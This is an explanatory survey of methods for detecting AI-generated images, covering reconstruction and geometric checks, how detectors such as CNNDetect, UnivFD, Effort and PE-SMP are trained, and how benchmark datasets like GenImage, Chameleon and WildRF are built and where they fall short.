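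The reconstruction tests DIRE and AEROBLADE both did poorly in a later comparison. *Effective Synthetic Image Detection via Noise Residual Clustering* (2026) reports average accuracies of 61.9% for DIRE and 69.2% for AEROBLADE on images from eight generators. DIRE reached 87.6% on Midjourney but only about 51% on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Some of the early success of reconstruction tests may have come from differences in file format between the real and generated images.

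AEROBLADE's individual results don't fit its mechanism well either. It should do best on generators with a latent decoder, yet its accuracy was 67% on Stable Diffusion 1.4, which has one, and 85% on GLIDE, which does not. A badly placed threshold could explain the Stable Diffusion result. The GLIDE result suggests the score also reflects something else, possibly how simple the images are. For example, the toy decoder would return a photograph of a clear blue sky unchanged, because neighbouring pixels in it are already equal.

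The same toy example shows other ways the test can fail. If compression changes a generated row from 4, 4, 2, 2 to 5, 3, 2, 2, the decoder no longer returns it exactly, so it looks more like a photograph. The decoder may also fail to reproduce an image made by a different decoder, which is a problem with commercial generators whose decoders are secret. A laundered photograph has already lost the detail that the decoder cannot store, so it should come back almost unchanged, as a generated image would.

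### Shadows, reflections and perspective

Errors in the geometry of a scene don't depend on individual pixel values. Light travels in straight lines, so a line drawn in the picture from the tip of a shadow through the matching point on the object leads to the light source. If a single lamp lights the scene, the lines for all objects must meet at one point, whatever the shape of the ground. The same is true of sunlight, although the lines meet below the horizon when the sun is behind the camera. Two lines nearly always cross somewhere, so a useful check needs at least three pairs of points.

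Reflections allow a similar check. The lines that connect objects to their reflections in a flat mirror are parallel in the real scene, so perspective makes them converge on one point in a picture. If the lines miss a common point by more than the analyst's uncertainty in marking the objects and their reflections, the reflection is wrong.

Corvi and colleagues, citing two 2022 analyses by the forensics researcher Hany Farid, attribute errors such as inconsistent shadows to the lack of an explicit three-dimensional model in diffusion generators. A generator can draw a plausible shadow for each object without calculating where the light is. It learns from photographs in which the shadows agree, but nothing in its training directly requires the shadows it draws to agree.

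These checks still work after most of the processing that destroys pixel traces. Compressing or shrinking an image makes points harder to locate, but straight lines stay straight, as they do when the image is stretched. However, cropping can remove a shadow or the object casting it, and many scenes, such as a street on an overcast day, have nothing to measure. An analyst also has to rule out innocent explanations for an apparent inconsistency, such as a second lamp or a curved mirror.

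Generators are getting better at rendering scenes, which is a bigger problem. In 2022, Corvi and colleagues expected that new diffusion models would soon get lighting and perspective right. Zhou and colleagues write that advances since then have markedly reduced visible errors overall, though they do not count mistakes in shadows or reflections. As with the number of fingers on a hand, finding an error is therefore much stronger evidence that an image is generated than finding none is evidence that it is real.

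The available evidence depends on how the image reached the person checking it. In a file straight from the generator, fine pixel traces can be extremely precise. Mandelli and colleagues' simple peak detector caught every Midjourney image, although they expect that ordinary JPEG compression would easily defeat it. In a screenshot of a compressed copy, shadows may be the only evidence left to measure, and a good generator may have rendered them correctly.

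## How are detectors trained to recognise generated images?

Developers usually train a detector by showing a neural network many images labelled as real or generated, and adjusting it until its scores match the labels. They rarely program it to look for a particular trace. The network learns which traces to use from the training images, but it may come to rely on one that only the generators in its training data leave. Most changes in training methods since 2019 have been attempts to prevent this.

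### The basic recipe

*CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) set out the method that most later detectors adapt. The first step is to collect real and generated images. The team trained its detector, now usually called CNNDetect, on 360,000 images generated by ProGAN and 360,000 photographs. The generated images came from 20 versions of ProGAN, each trained on one subject, such as cats, buses or sofas. The photographs came from those versions' training data, and the team cropped and resized them as ProGAN's developers had. This left few differences between the two sets other than whether the images were generated.

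The second step is augmentation, which means altering the training images at random. The team gave each image a 50% chance of being blurred and a 50% chance of being compressed as a JPEG, varying the strength each time. They measured the effect by average precision, which summarises precision, the share of flagged images that really are generated, over all thresholds. On equal numbers of real and generated images, guessing scores about 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Augmentation raised the score from 0.722 to 0.882 on images from BigGAN and from 0.670 to 0.981 on images from GauGAN, even though the test images had not been blurred or compressed. This is probably because blur and compression destroy the finest traces, so the network has to learn coarser ones that more generators share. Augmentation lowered the score from 0.936 to 0.639 on photographs that a neural network had enlarged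 and sharpened, where fine detail was the only evidence.

CNNDetect uses ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network already trained to sort photographs by subject. The team replaced ResNet-50's last layer with one that produces a single score between 0 and 1.

Training then adjusts the network's weights to minimise its classification error. The usual measure of error, or loss, is binary cross-entropy:

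L = −∑ log *p*(*g*) − ∑ log(1 − *p*(*r*))

Here *p* is the detector's score, *g* runs over the generated training images and *r* over the real ones. A generated image with a score of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, one with 0.5 adds 0.69, and one with 0.1 adds 2.30, so confident mistakes add the most. For real images, higher scores add more to the loss. The training program takes a small batch of images (64 for CNNDetect), calculates whether raising each weight would increase or reduce the loss, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. It repeats this until accuracy on a separate set of images stops improving.

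The last step is to set a threshold. A threshold that works well for the generator used in training may work poorly for others. In a test on StyleGAN, CNNDetect classified 87.1% of images correctly with its original threshold and would have reached 96.8% with the best possible one. Adjusting the threshold using just one real and one generated image from each test set raised accuracy on StyleGAN to 91.9% but lowered it on StarGAN from 91.7% to 86.0%, so two images are too few to rely on.

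CNNDetect was trained on images from one generator, ProGAN. Its average precision over 11 generators, including ProGAN, was 0.926. It also reached 0.991 on StyleGAN2, which came out after the team first wrote up their results. For a while, it seemed that a detector trained on one generator might work on nearly all of them.

### Why a frozen encoder helped

Detectors trained on GAN images can fail on images from diffusion models. In *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models*, Ojha, Li and Lee (2023) tested CNNDetect, which was trained on ProGAN images, on a latent diffusion model. It correctly labelled 99.6% of the real images but only 3.1% of the generated ones. When they examined how the network arranged images internally, they found that ProGAN's images formed one tight cluster, while photographs and diffusion images were mixed together in another.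 "Real" had become what they call a sink class, a category for everything that lacks the GAN's pattern.

A network can bring the loss close to zero by learning to recognise only ProGAN's pattern, because the loss formula has no term for learning what photographs have in common.

Ojha and colleagues' remedy, UnivFD, starts from a pretrained encoder, a large vision network trained for general purposes. They chose CLIP, which was trained to match 400 million images with their captions and turns any image into a list of 768 numbers. They trained only a linear classifier on top of CLIP, leaving CLIP itself unchanged ("frozen"). The classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score. A simpler version has no trained classifier and gives a new image the label of the training image with the most similar CLIP numbers.

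Freezing CLIP helped because the linear classifier could only weigh features that CLIP already calculated, and could not learn new ones from pixels just to detect ProGAN images. CLIP had developed its features for describing pictures of every kind, and some of them evidently distinguish both ProGAN and diffusion images from photographs. On diffusion and autoregressive generators, the linear classifier was right about 82% of the time, compared with 53% to 58% for versions of CNNDetect. When Ojha and colleagues trained all of CLIP instead, average accuracy over all 19 test sets was 60.6%, compared with 81.4% with CLIP frozen.

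Full training performed better in a later experiment. In *Orthogonal Subspace Decomposition for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) also trained on ProGAN and used the same 19 test sets, but their fully trained CLIP scored 86.2%, compared with 81.0% for a frozen one. The two teams probably differed in details such as how fast they let the weights change. Full training can therefore work, but it makes it easier for the network to rely on a single generator's pattern.

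The early detectors CNNDetect and UnivFD are now mainly baselines. *Scaling Up AI-Generated Image Detection with Generator-Aware Prototypes* (Qin, Ji and colleagues, 2025) reports that CNNDetect still scores 75.3% on the mostly GAN-made images of its original benchmark, but between 50.3% and 57.0% on five others. About 57% of the images in the benchmark where it scored 57.0% are real, so calling every image real would do as well. In a comparison across 11 benchmarks by Tianyu Wang and colleagues, the published UnivFD averaged 57.6%.

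Newer training images help UnivFD more than CNNDetect. *SSAFE* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested versions of both detectors trained on 288,000 images, with ProGAN and Stable Diffusion 1.4 as the generators. On the AIGIBench benchmark, CNNDetect caught 11.6% of the generated images and UnivFD caught 71.5%, but UnivFD also wrongly flagged 26.7% of the real images.

### Better encoders and light tuning

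Replacing CLIP with a newer encoder makes UnivFD's method more accurate. Lee and colleagues used the same 288,000 images to train a linear classifier on top of a frozen Perception Encoder, a 2025 network that also learned from images and text. The resulting detector was 88.5% accurate on AIGIBench, compared with 72.5% for UnivFD.

Lee and colleagues think encoders separate real images from generated ones better when they learn from text as well as images, since they saw much weaker separation in the DINO family, which learns from images alone. *Spherical Multi-Prototype Learning for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports results that only partly fit this explanation. Averaged over seven benchmarks, a linear classifier on DINOv3 had an average precision of 0.935, compared with 0.728 for one on CLIP, but their accuracies were similar, at 70.0% and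 67.6%. The DINOv3 classifier ranked the images well, but its threshold was poorly placed, so it flagged more than half of the real images as generated.

A frozen encoder cannot learn traces it does not already capture, so many current detectors change it slightly. The most common technique, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), keeps the original weights and adds a small trained correction to them. Yan and colleagues' method, Effort, restricts the changes further.

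Each layer of an encoder multiplies its input by matrices, large tables of weights. Effort first rewrites each matrix *W* in the layers it will train as a sum of simple components:

*W* = σ₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + σ₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + … + σₙ*u*ₙ*v*ₙᵀ

Each component responds to one pattern *v* in the input and outputs one pattern *u* with strength σ. The components are ordered from strongest to weakest, and the patterns are at right angles to one another, so none duplicates another. Effort freezes the strong components, which hold most of what the encoder has learned, and trains only the weak ones. Two penalties in the loss keep the patterns at right angles and the total strength unchanged, so that the new knowledge does not overwrite the old.

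The best version trained only the weakest component of each matrix, about 190,000 values in an encoder with 307 million. It was 95.2% accurate on the 19 test sets, compared with 93.5% for the best LoRA version and 86.2% for full training. Training 256 components reduced accuracy to 92.1%.

Yan and colleagues attribute the gain to keeping the encoder's features varied. They counted the independent directions needed to describe most of the variation in those features. The count was 479 for the untouched encoder, 316 for Effort, 304 for LoRA and 238 for full training. The low count for full training fits its poor result, but the counts for Effort and LoRA are too close to explain much of Effort's lead.

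Effort has held up better than UnivFD over time, but not well. Tianyu Wang and colleagues measured an average of 70.1% for the published version on their 11 benchmarks. Guo and colleagues report that a version trained on ProGAN exceeded 92% on every GAN in one benchmark but averaged only about 60% on the diffusion models. Ojha and colleagues found much the same weakness in CNNDetect.

### Comparing an image with prototypes

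A linear classifier applies the same weights to every image, whatever its subject. Guo and colleagues found that this ignores useful information. In the Perception Encoder's features, the direction of the shift from real to generated images differs slightly between birds and vehicles, and differs less between related subjects. Their detector, PE-SMP, therefore uses prototypes, which are reference points that represent typical real and generated images of a certain kind.

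PE-SMP keeps its encoder frozen. It takes features from a layer before the last and scales them to the same length, so that only their direction matters. It then sorts 4,096 training images into 16 groups by direction, without using content labels. For each group, training places one real and one generated prototype on opposite sides of the group's centre. The direction between the two prototypes combines a shift common to all groups with one specific to that group.

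PE-SMP scores a new image by measuring the angle between its features and both prototypes in every group. If an image is 50 degrees from a group's real prototype and 40 degrees from the generated one, that group contributes 10 degrees towards "generated". The final score is a weighted average of these differences, with the most weight on the groups the image most resembles. A score above zero means "generated". Before this comparison, a small trained network may rotate the image's features by up to 30 degrees.

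PE-SMP was trained only on images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and matching photographs. It averaged 97.2% on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.3% for the best of 11 other detectors. Most of that lead comes from the encoder, since a linear classifier on the encoder's features reached 88.1%. The prototypes mainly reduced the false positive rate, from 22.7% to 3.6%, while recall hardly changed. Average precision rose only from 0.990 to 0.997, so a better threshold might have achieved much of the same improvement with the linear classifier.

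The method is also sensitive to its settings. With 64 groups instead of 16, accuracy on the Chameleon benchmark fell from 96.1% to 73.9%. The settings Guo and colleagues chose were the best of those they tried on Chameleon, which is one of the seven test benchmarks, so the average may be somewhat too high.

Qin and colleagues use prototypes to handle many generators. Their detector, GAPL, first trains a small network on CLIP's features with images from just three generators (ProGAN, Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Midjourney) and as many real images. It extracts 64 main patterns from the results as prototypes, half from real images and half from generated ones. In a second stage, it trains on images from thousands of generators and represents each image as a mixture of the prototypes, while LoRA adjusts the encoder. Accuracy on four benchmarks was 71.9% without LoRA, 88.5% with LoRA but no prototypes,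 and 95.5% with both.

### Learning from patches

Current encoders divide an image into small squares, called patches, and calculate features for each one. A label for the whole image does not identify which patches contain the evidence. PRL, a method by Tianyu Wang and colleagues, supplies that information by mixing real and generated patches in a single image.

The training images come in pairs, each a photograph and a copy that has passed through Stable Diffusion's encoder and decoder. Both show the same scene, so a patch can move from one to the other without a visible seam. Training then proceeds as follows:

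1. PRL makes two mixed versions of each pair, choosing at random which of the 441 patches come from the photograph and which from the copy. One version contains more copied patches than the other.
2. DINOv3, adjusted with LoRA, processes both versions, and a linear classifier scores every patch.
3. PRL compares each patch's score in the two versions. Labelling every patch "real" or "generated" would be simpler, but the encoder lets patches influence one another, so a real patch looks more suspicious when its neighbours are generated.
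4. To correct for this, PRL uses the patches that did not change. Suppose patches that are real in both versions rise by 0.3 on average, and patches that switch from real to copied rise by 1.0. The surroundings account for 0.3, which leaves 0.7 as the effect of the switch. The loss falls as this difference grows.
5. Two further terms make the unchanged patches shift together and give the version with more copied patches a higher average score. A separate classifier learns to judge the whole image with the usual cross-entropy loss.

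After training, PRL needs only the image it is checking. It averaged 95.7% on the 11 benchmarks, compared with 89.2% for DDA, an earlier detector trained on the same pairs. But DDA used an older encoder and reached 93.2% with DINOv3, so the encoder accounts for about 4 points of PRL's lead and the patch method for 2.5. The correction for neighbouring patches seems to matter. On four benchmarks, Wang and colleagues found that labelling each patch without it scored 3.7 points lower than PRL, and slightly lower than using no patch labels. PRL is little use on face swaps, where it scored 55.3%.

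The table compares the balanced accuracy of five of these detectors on two benchmarks of images from the internet. Chameleon's generated images come from online art communities, and WildRF's images come from Facebook, Reddit and Twitter. Guo and colleagues measured PE-SMP, and Tianyu Wang and colleagues measured the other four.

| Detector | Encoder | What training changes | Chameleon | WildRF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
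| UnivFD | CLIP | A linear classifier | 50.7% | 55.1% |
| Effort | CLIP | The weakest components of the encoder's matrices | 58.8% | 73.0% |
| GAPL | CLIP | Small corrections (LoRA), mapping to prototypes | 69.3% | 86.0% |
| PRL | DINOv3 | Small corrections (LoRA), patch and image classifiers | 90.0% | 97.6% |
| PE-SMP | Perception Encoder | Prototypes and a small adapter | 96.1% | 98.3% |

### Detectors that explain their verdict

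None of these detectors explains its verdict. Some developers instead train a vision-language model to write an explanation along with its verdict. Lee and colleagues describe one such model, AIGI-Holmes, which first learns to imitate example answers and then learns from pairs of answers to favour the one that annotators preferred. This training requires a lot of carefully annotated data.

The explanations do not seem to make detectors more accurate. In Lee and colleagues' comparison, AIGI-Holmes scored between 97.3% and 99.9% on six recent generators, while their linear classifier, which gives no explanations, scored at least 99.9% on each. An explanation may still help a person decide what to check, such as a misshapen hand or an impossible reflection. But a model trained to write reasons that people prefer may not have reached its verdict for those reasons.

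### Variety of data or a better design?

Park and Owens (2024) argue in *Community Forensics* that detectors fail on images from unseen generators mainly because their training data come from too few generators. They downloaded 4,763 latent diffusion models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and made about 400 images with each. Many of the models were versions of Stable Diffusion that users had adapted. They also included images from other open and commercial generators, for a total of 2.7 million images from 4,803 generators.

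In their main experiment, they kept the number of training images fixed and varied only the number of generators. Adding generators improved detection, especially on GANs and on diffusion models that work directly on pixels. This is surprising because all the added generators were latent diffusion models. One possible reason is that each adapted model processes its images slightly differently, so a detector that relied on the quirks of one would fail on the rest. The CNNDetect team had found a similar effect for subject matter. Average precision rose from 0.813 with 72,000 training images of two subjects to 0.878 with the same number of images spread over 20 subjects.

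Lee and colleagues' results seem to suggest the opposite. They started with 50,000 images from 28 sources, each a generator paired with a type of content, and used the Perception Encoder to measure how much the sources differed. They grouped similar sources, kept eight that represented the groups, and trained a linear classifier on only 10,000 images. On RealWorldBench, their own collection of recent photographs and generated images, the classifier was 96.4% accurate, compared with 96.0% when trained on the full set and 94.9% when trained on eight sources picked at random. On AIGIBench, accuracy was 89.4% with the selected sources, 90.3% with the full set and 86.3% with the random sources.

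Park and Owens show that variety helps when the amount of data stays the same, and Lee and colleagues show that a small, well-chosen set can retain most of the useful variety. These findings are compatible, and both imply that more images from the same generator add little. Park and Owens therefore took only a few hundred images from each model.

Studies differ on how many generators are enough, and the answer probably depends on how much the detector has to learn. Park and Owens trained whole networks, which can memorise the patterns of a few generators. Lee and colleagues trained one layer on an encoder that already separated real from generated images fairly well. More variety is of little use to a detector whose design cannot learn from it. Qin and colleagues found that a classifier on frozen CLIP became less accurate as they added generators, because the features of real and generated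 images increasingly overlapped. They also trained several designs on the same data from thousands of generators. Over four benchmarks, UnivFD's design averaged 59.8%, Effort's 77.5%, an ordinary image-recognition network called Swin 89.7%, and GAPL 95.5%.

However, training on eight sources instead of the full set lowered recall on RealWorldBench from 81.0% to 72.4% for the commercial generator Ideogram and from 84.6% to 77.9% for Seedream 3.

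The choice of encoder seems to matter at least as much as the number of generators in the training set, since PE-SMP did so well after training on only one generator. But some of that advantage may come from the encoder having already seen images from a variety of generators. Recent encoders learned from images collected after generators had become popular, and these probably included many generated ones. If so, the advantage could shrink on images from generators newer than the encoder.

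Variety in the real images matters just as much but gets less attention. Lee and colleagues trained the same kind of classifier on 50,000 images from OpenFake, a dataset covering 35 generation methods. It caught 94.9% of the generated images in RealWorldBench but also flagged 70.3% of the real photographs. Training on their own set of 10,000 images, which included recent high-resolution photographs, reduced the share of real photographs flagged to 1.7% with almost the same recall.

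## What are the main benchmark datasets, and how are they built?

A detector benchmark consists of real images, generated images, a split of both into training and test sets, and a scoring rule. Its builders choose each of these, and their choices determine what a good score means.

### What each choice decides

A detector's measured false positive rate depends on which real images the benchmark includes. In ForenSynths, the dataset that Wang and colleagues built for CNNDetect, the real images in both the training and test sets match the corresponding generator's output in subject and size. This makes the test fair, but most of the images are only 256 pixels wide, so a low false positive rate on them is weak evidence of how a detector will perform on photographs from a modern phone.

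The choice of generated images determines which detector failures a benchmark can reveal. Testing on a random sample of a generator's output measures how often a detector catches a typical image, while testing on only the most convincing images measures how well it works against a careful forger.

How a dataset is split into training and test images determines whether the test images are new to the detector in any important way. *WildFake* (Hong, Feng et al., 2024) sets aside a random fifth of each generator's images for testing, so every generator in the test set also appears in the training set. A detector trained and tested this way was 99.1% accurate, but the same network was 77.1% accurate when it was trained only on images from GANs and tested on images from diffusion models. *Real-Time Deepfake Detection in the Real-World* (Cavia, Horwitz et al., 2024) instead splits its WildRF dataset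 by website. Detectors train on images from Reddit and are tested on images from Reddit, X and Facebook.

The same scene can also appear in both the training and test sets. In *A Benchmark Dataset for MLLM-Generated Image Detection*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) generated many of their images from particular real ones. They keep each real image and all its generated versions in the same split, so a detector can't succeed by remembering the scene.

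The choice of metric affects which failures are visible in a benchmark's results. For ForenSynths, Wang and colleagues chose average precision because it needs no threshold. They also describe it as insensitive to the proportions of real and generated images, but this is wrong, because a detector that guesses gets an average precision equal to the share of generated images. In the Chameleon dataset, for example, guessing scores 0.429, compared with 0.5 on a balanced dataset. AUC does not have this problem. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Generated Image Detection a Solved Problem?*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2025) introduced AIGIBench, a benchmark that reports accuracy on real and generated images separately, which makes it easy to spot a detector that calls nearly everything real.

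### The main datasets

| Dataset | Size | Generators | Real images | Made to test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForenSynths (2019) | 720,000 training images, about 72,000 test images | ProGAN for training, 11 models for testing | Each model's own training data | Whether training on one generator is enough to detect others |
| GenImage (2023) | 2.68 million | Seven diffusion models and one GAN | ImageNet | The same, mainly for diffusion models and with more varied subjects |
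| Synthbuster (2023) | 9,000 generated images, used with 1,000 photographs | Nine diffusion models, some of them commercial | RAISE, a collection of unprocessed camera files | Detection of high-quality diffusion images |
| WildFake (2024) | About 3.7 million | GANs, diffusion models and others, including models adapted by users | Public collections such as COCO, ImageNet and LAION-5B | Transfer between types, designs and versions of generator |
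| Chameleon (2024) | 26,033 | Mixed, mostly unknown | Unsplash, a site for free photographs | Images that people take for real |
| WildRF (2024) | 4,900 | Unknown | Posts on Reddit, X and Facebook | Images as they circulate on social media |
| AIGIBench (2025) | 25 test subsets | 23 known methods, plus images from social media and art sites | Two collections of faces and one of everyday objects | New generators, altered files and ways of preparing images |
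| OpenFake (2025) | Nearly 4 million | 35 generation methods, open and commercial | LAION-400M, a collection of captioned web images | Recent generators and politically sensitive subjects |
| GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2 set (2026) | 726 real and 726 generated images for each generator | Two | Not stated | Documents, screenshots and local edits as well as natural scenes |

Papers about one dataset sometimes misdescribe another. Cavia and colleagues write that GenImage covers 100 of ImageNet's classes, but it covers all 1,000. Hong and colleagues swap GenImage's totals for real and generated images. They also report the number of generated images in their own dataset, WildFake, as 2.56 million in a table and 2.68 million in the text.

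### Controlled datasets: GenImage

The builders of a controlled dataset generate the images themselves, so they know which program made each one and from what prompt. *GenImage* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is based on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, such as Samoyed dogs, guitars and lighthouses. For each class, eight generators together produced 1,350 images, 1,300 for training and 50 for testing. Six of the generators take text, and their prompt was "photo of" followed by the class name, translated into Chinese for Wukong. The other two, ADM and BigGAN, received the class label instead.

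GenImage has eight subsets, each containing one generator's images and about as many photographs. No photograph appears in more than one subset. Researchers usually train a detector on the Stable Diffusion 1.4 subset, test it on all eight and report the average result.

That average includes the generator used for training and two similar ones. Zhu and colleagues trained ResNet-50, the image-recognition network that CNNDetect also uses, on the Stable Diffusion 1.4 subset. It was 99.9% accurate on new images from that generator, 99.7% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 98.2% on Wukong, which has a similar design. On the other five generators, its accuracy was between 52.0% and 61.9%. Its average accuracy was 72.1% over all eight generators but 55.8% over those five.

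Results also depend on the training generator. Training on Stable Diffusion 1.4 gave the highest average of the eight generators, which is why Zhu and colleagues made it the standard. The same network averaged 58.6% after training on BigGAN. Training on each generator in turn and averaging all 64 results gives 66.9%, a better estimate of performance when nobody has picked the most favourable training set.

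Controlled datasets let researchers change one thing at a time, which is their main advantage. For example, Zhu and colleagues trained the network on 16,000 generated images, first as 100 classes of 160 images and then as 1,000 classes of 16. Spreading the images over more classes barely changed the average accuracy across generators, which was 68.7% with 100 classes and 68.4% with 1,000. Training on all 162,000 images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 raised it to 72.1%. Researchers couldn't run this experiment on images gathered from social media, because subject, generator and processing all vary together there.

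Controlling the prompts makes GenImage less realistic. Yan, Li and colleagues (2024) observe in *A Sanity Check for AI-generated Image Detection* that convincing images in online communities usually take hundreds or thousands of manual adjustments, whereas GenImage's prompts are only a few words long. Its generated images also come straight from the generator, although Zhu and colleagues added a separate test on shrunken, compressed and blurred copies. The file formats differ too. The photographs are JPEGs and the generated images are PNGs, and *Fake or JPEG?* (2024) showed that a detector trained on them can learn to detect JPEG compression instead of AI generation.

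Synthbuster is a much smaller controlled dataset meant only for testing. It contains 1,000 images from each of nine generators. The prompts describe the 1,000 RAISE photographs, so the generated images show roughly the same range of scenes. Because the photographs are unprocessed camera files, they suit research on fine pixel traces better than ImageNet's compressed pictures, but they are less like the photographs a fact-checker receives.

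### Collected datasets: Chameleon and WildRF

Collected datasets consist of images that other people have made and posted. To build Chameleon, Yan, Li and colleagues used GPT-4 to write search terms. With these they gathered more than 150,000 generated images from ArtStation, Civitai and Liblib, three sites where people share AI art, and more than 20,000 photographs from Unsplash. They removed images that were small, duplicate or indecent, or that matched their descriptions poorly.

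Twenty annotators then judged whether a camera could have taken each generated image, without knowing how the images had been made. Two people judged each image independently, and the team kept only those that both took for real. The final dataset has 11,170 generated images, roughly one in 13 of those collected, and 14,863 photographs.

Chameleon's generated images are much closer to competent forgeries than GenImage's are. Most have a resolution above 720p, and many come from models that users had adapted for their own purposes. Yan, Li and colleagues trained nine existing detectors on all of GenImage, and eight of them detected fewer than 10% of these images. The ninth, UnivFD, detected 85.5% but also wrongly flagged 58.4% of the real photographs.

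It is hard to say why detectors failed on Chameleon, because the generators are unknown and no labels separate possible causes such as an unfamiliar generator, heavy retouching or the website's compression. The dataset also keeps only the generated images that annotators mistook for real, so a detector's recall on them does not estimate its recall on generated images in general. This recall can't be used to compare detectors with people either, because the annotators' recall on the same images is zero by design.

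Selection also left the two classes with different mixes of subjects. The search terms were the same for both, but people appear in 53% of the generated images that were kept and only 25% of the photographs. Animals appear in 3% and 27%, respectively. A program that labeled every picture of a person generated and every other picture real would be right 65.4% of the time. The best detector in the original tests, AIDE, which Yan, Li and colleagues designed themselves, scored 65.8%. Later detectors have scored far higher, so they must be using more than the subject. Still, small differences between scores on Chameleon could come from how a detector treats pictures of people.

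Cavia and colleagues built WildRF by searching for hashtags by hand. They collected real images from tags such as #nofilter and #streetphotography, and generated images from tags such as #midjourney and #aigenerated. Because both classes came from the same websites, they had been through the same resizing and compression, which removes one of the differences between real and generated images that cause problems in GenImage.

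WildRF is small, with 2,400 training images and 2,500 test images, but the training images are very useful. Of six detectors trained on ProGAN images, the best was 68.3% accurate on WildRF. After training on WildRF's Reddit images instead, the same six designs scored between 72.5% and 85.7%. The test set's size is more of a problem, because only 320 of its images come from Facebook. An accuracy of 82% on those images has a margin of error of about four percentage points either way, enough to reverse the order of several detectors.

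### Datasets that combine both approaches

WildFake, AIGIBench and OpenFake are designed to combine the labels of a controlled dataset with the variety of a collected one. Hong and colleagues generated some of WildFake's images with published models and took others from Civitai and Midjourney, where users post their own work. They then grouped the generators by type, design, version and age, and, for Stable Diffusion, by whether users had adapted the model. Researchers can hold out any of these groups to see where a detector stops working, but the default split is random and doesn't hold out whole groups.

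AIGIBench has 25 subsets. Of these, 23 each contain images from one known method, while the other two contain images from unknown generators, one collected from social media and the other from art sites. Li and colleagues gathered more images than they needed, removed near-duplicates and unattractive pictures with automatic tools, and discarded obvious fakes by hand. This selection is less strict than Chameleon's, but it also makes the test harder than a random sample would.

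The overall AIGIBench average is hard to interpret because the known methods include five face-swapping programs and five that place a given person in a new scene. Two detectors with the same average may succeed on completely different types of fake. The real images come in equal parts from FFHQ, CelebA-HQ and Open Images. The first two contain only faces, so about two thirds of the real images are faces, whereas the prompts for the text-to-image generators cover people, animals, objects and landscapes equally.

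OpenFake is much larger and focuses on the kind of image that might spread as political disinformation. It combines about 3 million real images with nearly 1 million generated ones. Its developers also set up a public platform where people try to create images that fool a detector, and the images that succeed can be added to the dataset.

### How quickly a dataset ages

A dataset can become less useful as detectors improve. On GenImage, the best detector that Zhu and colleagues trained on Stable Diffusion 1.4 averaged 74.8% in 2023. AIDE reached 86.9% in 2024, and by 2026 the best result listed by Guo and colleagues was 99.6%. Guo and colleagues call the benchmark nearly saturated, and note that most of the detectors they compared still scored only 46% to 75% on collected images. GenImage is now of little use for ranking good detectors, though a low score on it still indicates a poor one.

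The generators become outdated too, often before detectors can reliably identify their images. Li and colleagues dated all eight of GenImage's generators to 2022 or earlier, along with 17 of WildFake's 22, although WildFake only appeared in 2024. They dated 11 of AIGIBench's 25 to 2024 or later, but two years on, even those are old. Collected datasets such as Chameleon, whose images date from 2024 at the latest, have the same problem. Doing well on them shows that a detector can handle images made by skilled users of that time, but not that it can handle images from today's generators.

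Several groups have responded by building newer test sets. *Fleet* (2026) introduces Treasure, which includes closed commercial generators, and tests detectors on models ranging from Stable Diffusion 2.1 to Nano Banana Pro. AI-GenBench presents generators in order of release. But if a benchmark adds generators every few months, scores from different versions are not comparable unless someone reruns the older detectors.

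### Wrong labels

Generated images can also end up in the "real" class. This is hardly a risk for ImageNet, which dates from 2009, long before the first convincing generator. The risk is serious for datasets of recent photographs collected from the web, because a person who posts a generated picture can tag it #photography. Older photographs have more reliable labels, but they do not represent current cameras, some of which use neural networks to add detail.

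Even a few wrong labels matter when false positive rates are low. Suppose 20 of a benchmark's 1,000 "real" images are generated. A perfect detector would flag those 20 and appear to have a false positive rate of 2%. PE-SMP's measured rate across seven benchmarks was 3.6%, so an error of that size would account for more than half of that rate. In training data, the same mistake trains a detector to classify some generated images as real, probably the most convincing ones, since those are the hardest for builders to notice.

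Some images are probably also mislabeled as generated. Li and colleagues searched for generated images with hashtags that included #fakephoto, which people might also attach to an ordinary montage. WildRF's tags for generated images include #deepfake, which could bring in face swaps. If a detector correctly classifies such a picture as not generated, the benchmark counts this as a miss.

Buying or borrowing photographs directly from photographers, together with the original camera files, would make the labels more reliable, but it would be expensive for a dataset as large as WildFake or OpenFake.

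### Licences and closed generators

Researchers also need permission to share the images they collect. Yan, Li and colleagues accepted an image for Chameleon only if it had a Creative Commons licence that allows reuse or if its owner had given explicit permission. This makes the dataset safe to distribute, but it leaves out pictures whose makers cannot be found, and people who spread deceptive images rarely give permission. Five of the ten earlier datasets that Zhu and colleagues reviewed were not public. Cavia and colleagues could not use a collection of 800,000 generated images from X because it was not public, and it also contained no real images for comparison.

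Datasets built from commercial generators can be hard for other researchers to reproduce or extend. Anyone can download an open model such as Stable Diffusion 1.4 and make more images with the same version and settings, but a company that offers its generator only as an online service can change or withdraw it at any time. Researchers also can't pass photographs through a secret latent decoder to make the matched pairs that PRL uses for training. Open models are therefore much easier to study, and Community Forensics drew nearly all of its thousands of generators from them.

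### Edited and text-heavy images

Most of these datasets consist of wholly generated pictures of people, animals, objects and places, so they reveal little about how well detectors work on AI-edited photographs. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* provides a more suitable test set, with 30,000 photographs, an edited version of each, and a third version that restores the original pixels outside the edit. Half of the edits cover less than about 4% of the picture. The third version shows whether a detector responds to the edit itself or to traces the latent decoder leaves elsewhere in the picture. However, the test set uses old generators, including Stable Diffusion 1.4.

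Zhang, Yu and colleagues used current generators to build a benchmark that includes both edited images and images containing text. They made 726 images with each generator: 216 natural scenes, 313 documents, tables, receipts or web pages, and 197 that combine pictures with text, such as news pages and social media posts. The generator made some images from a written prompt alone and others from a model's description of a real image. In a third group, it altered part of a real image, such as the key information on a receipt. The researchers gave this group the same label as the wholly generated images and reported no separate results for it, so readers can't tell from the scores how much harder the edits are to detect.

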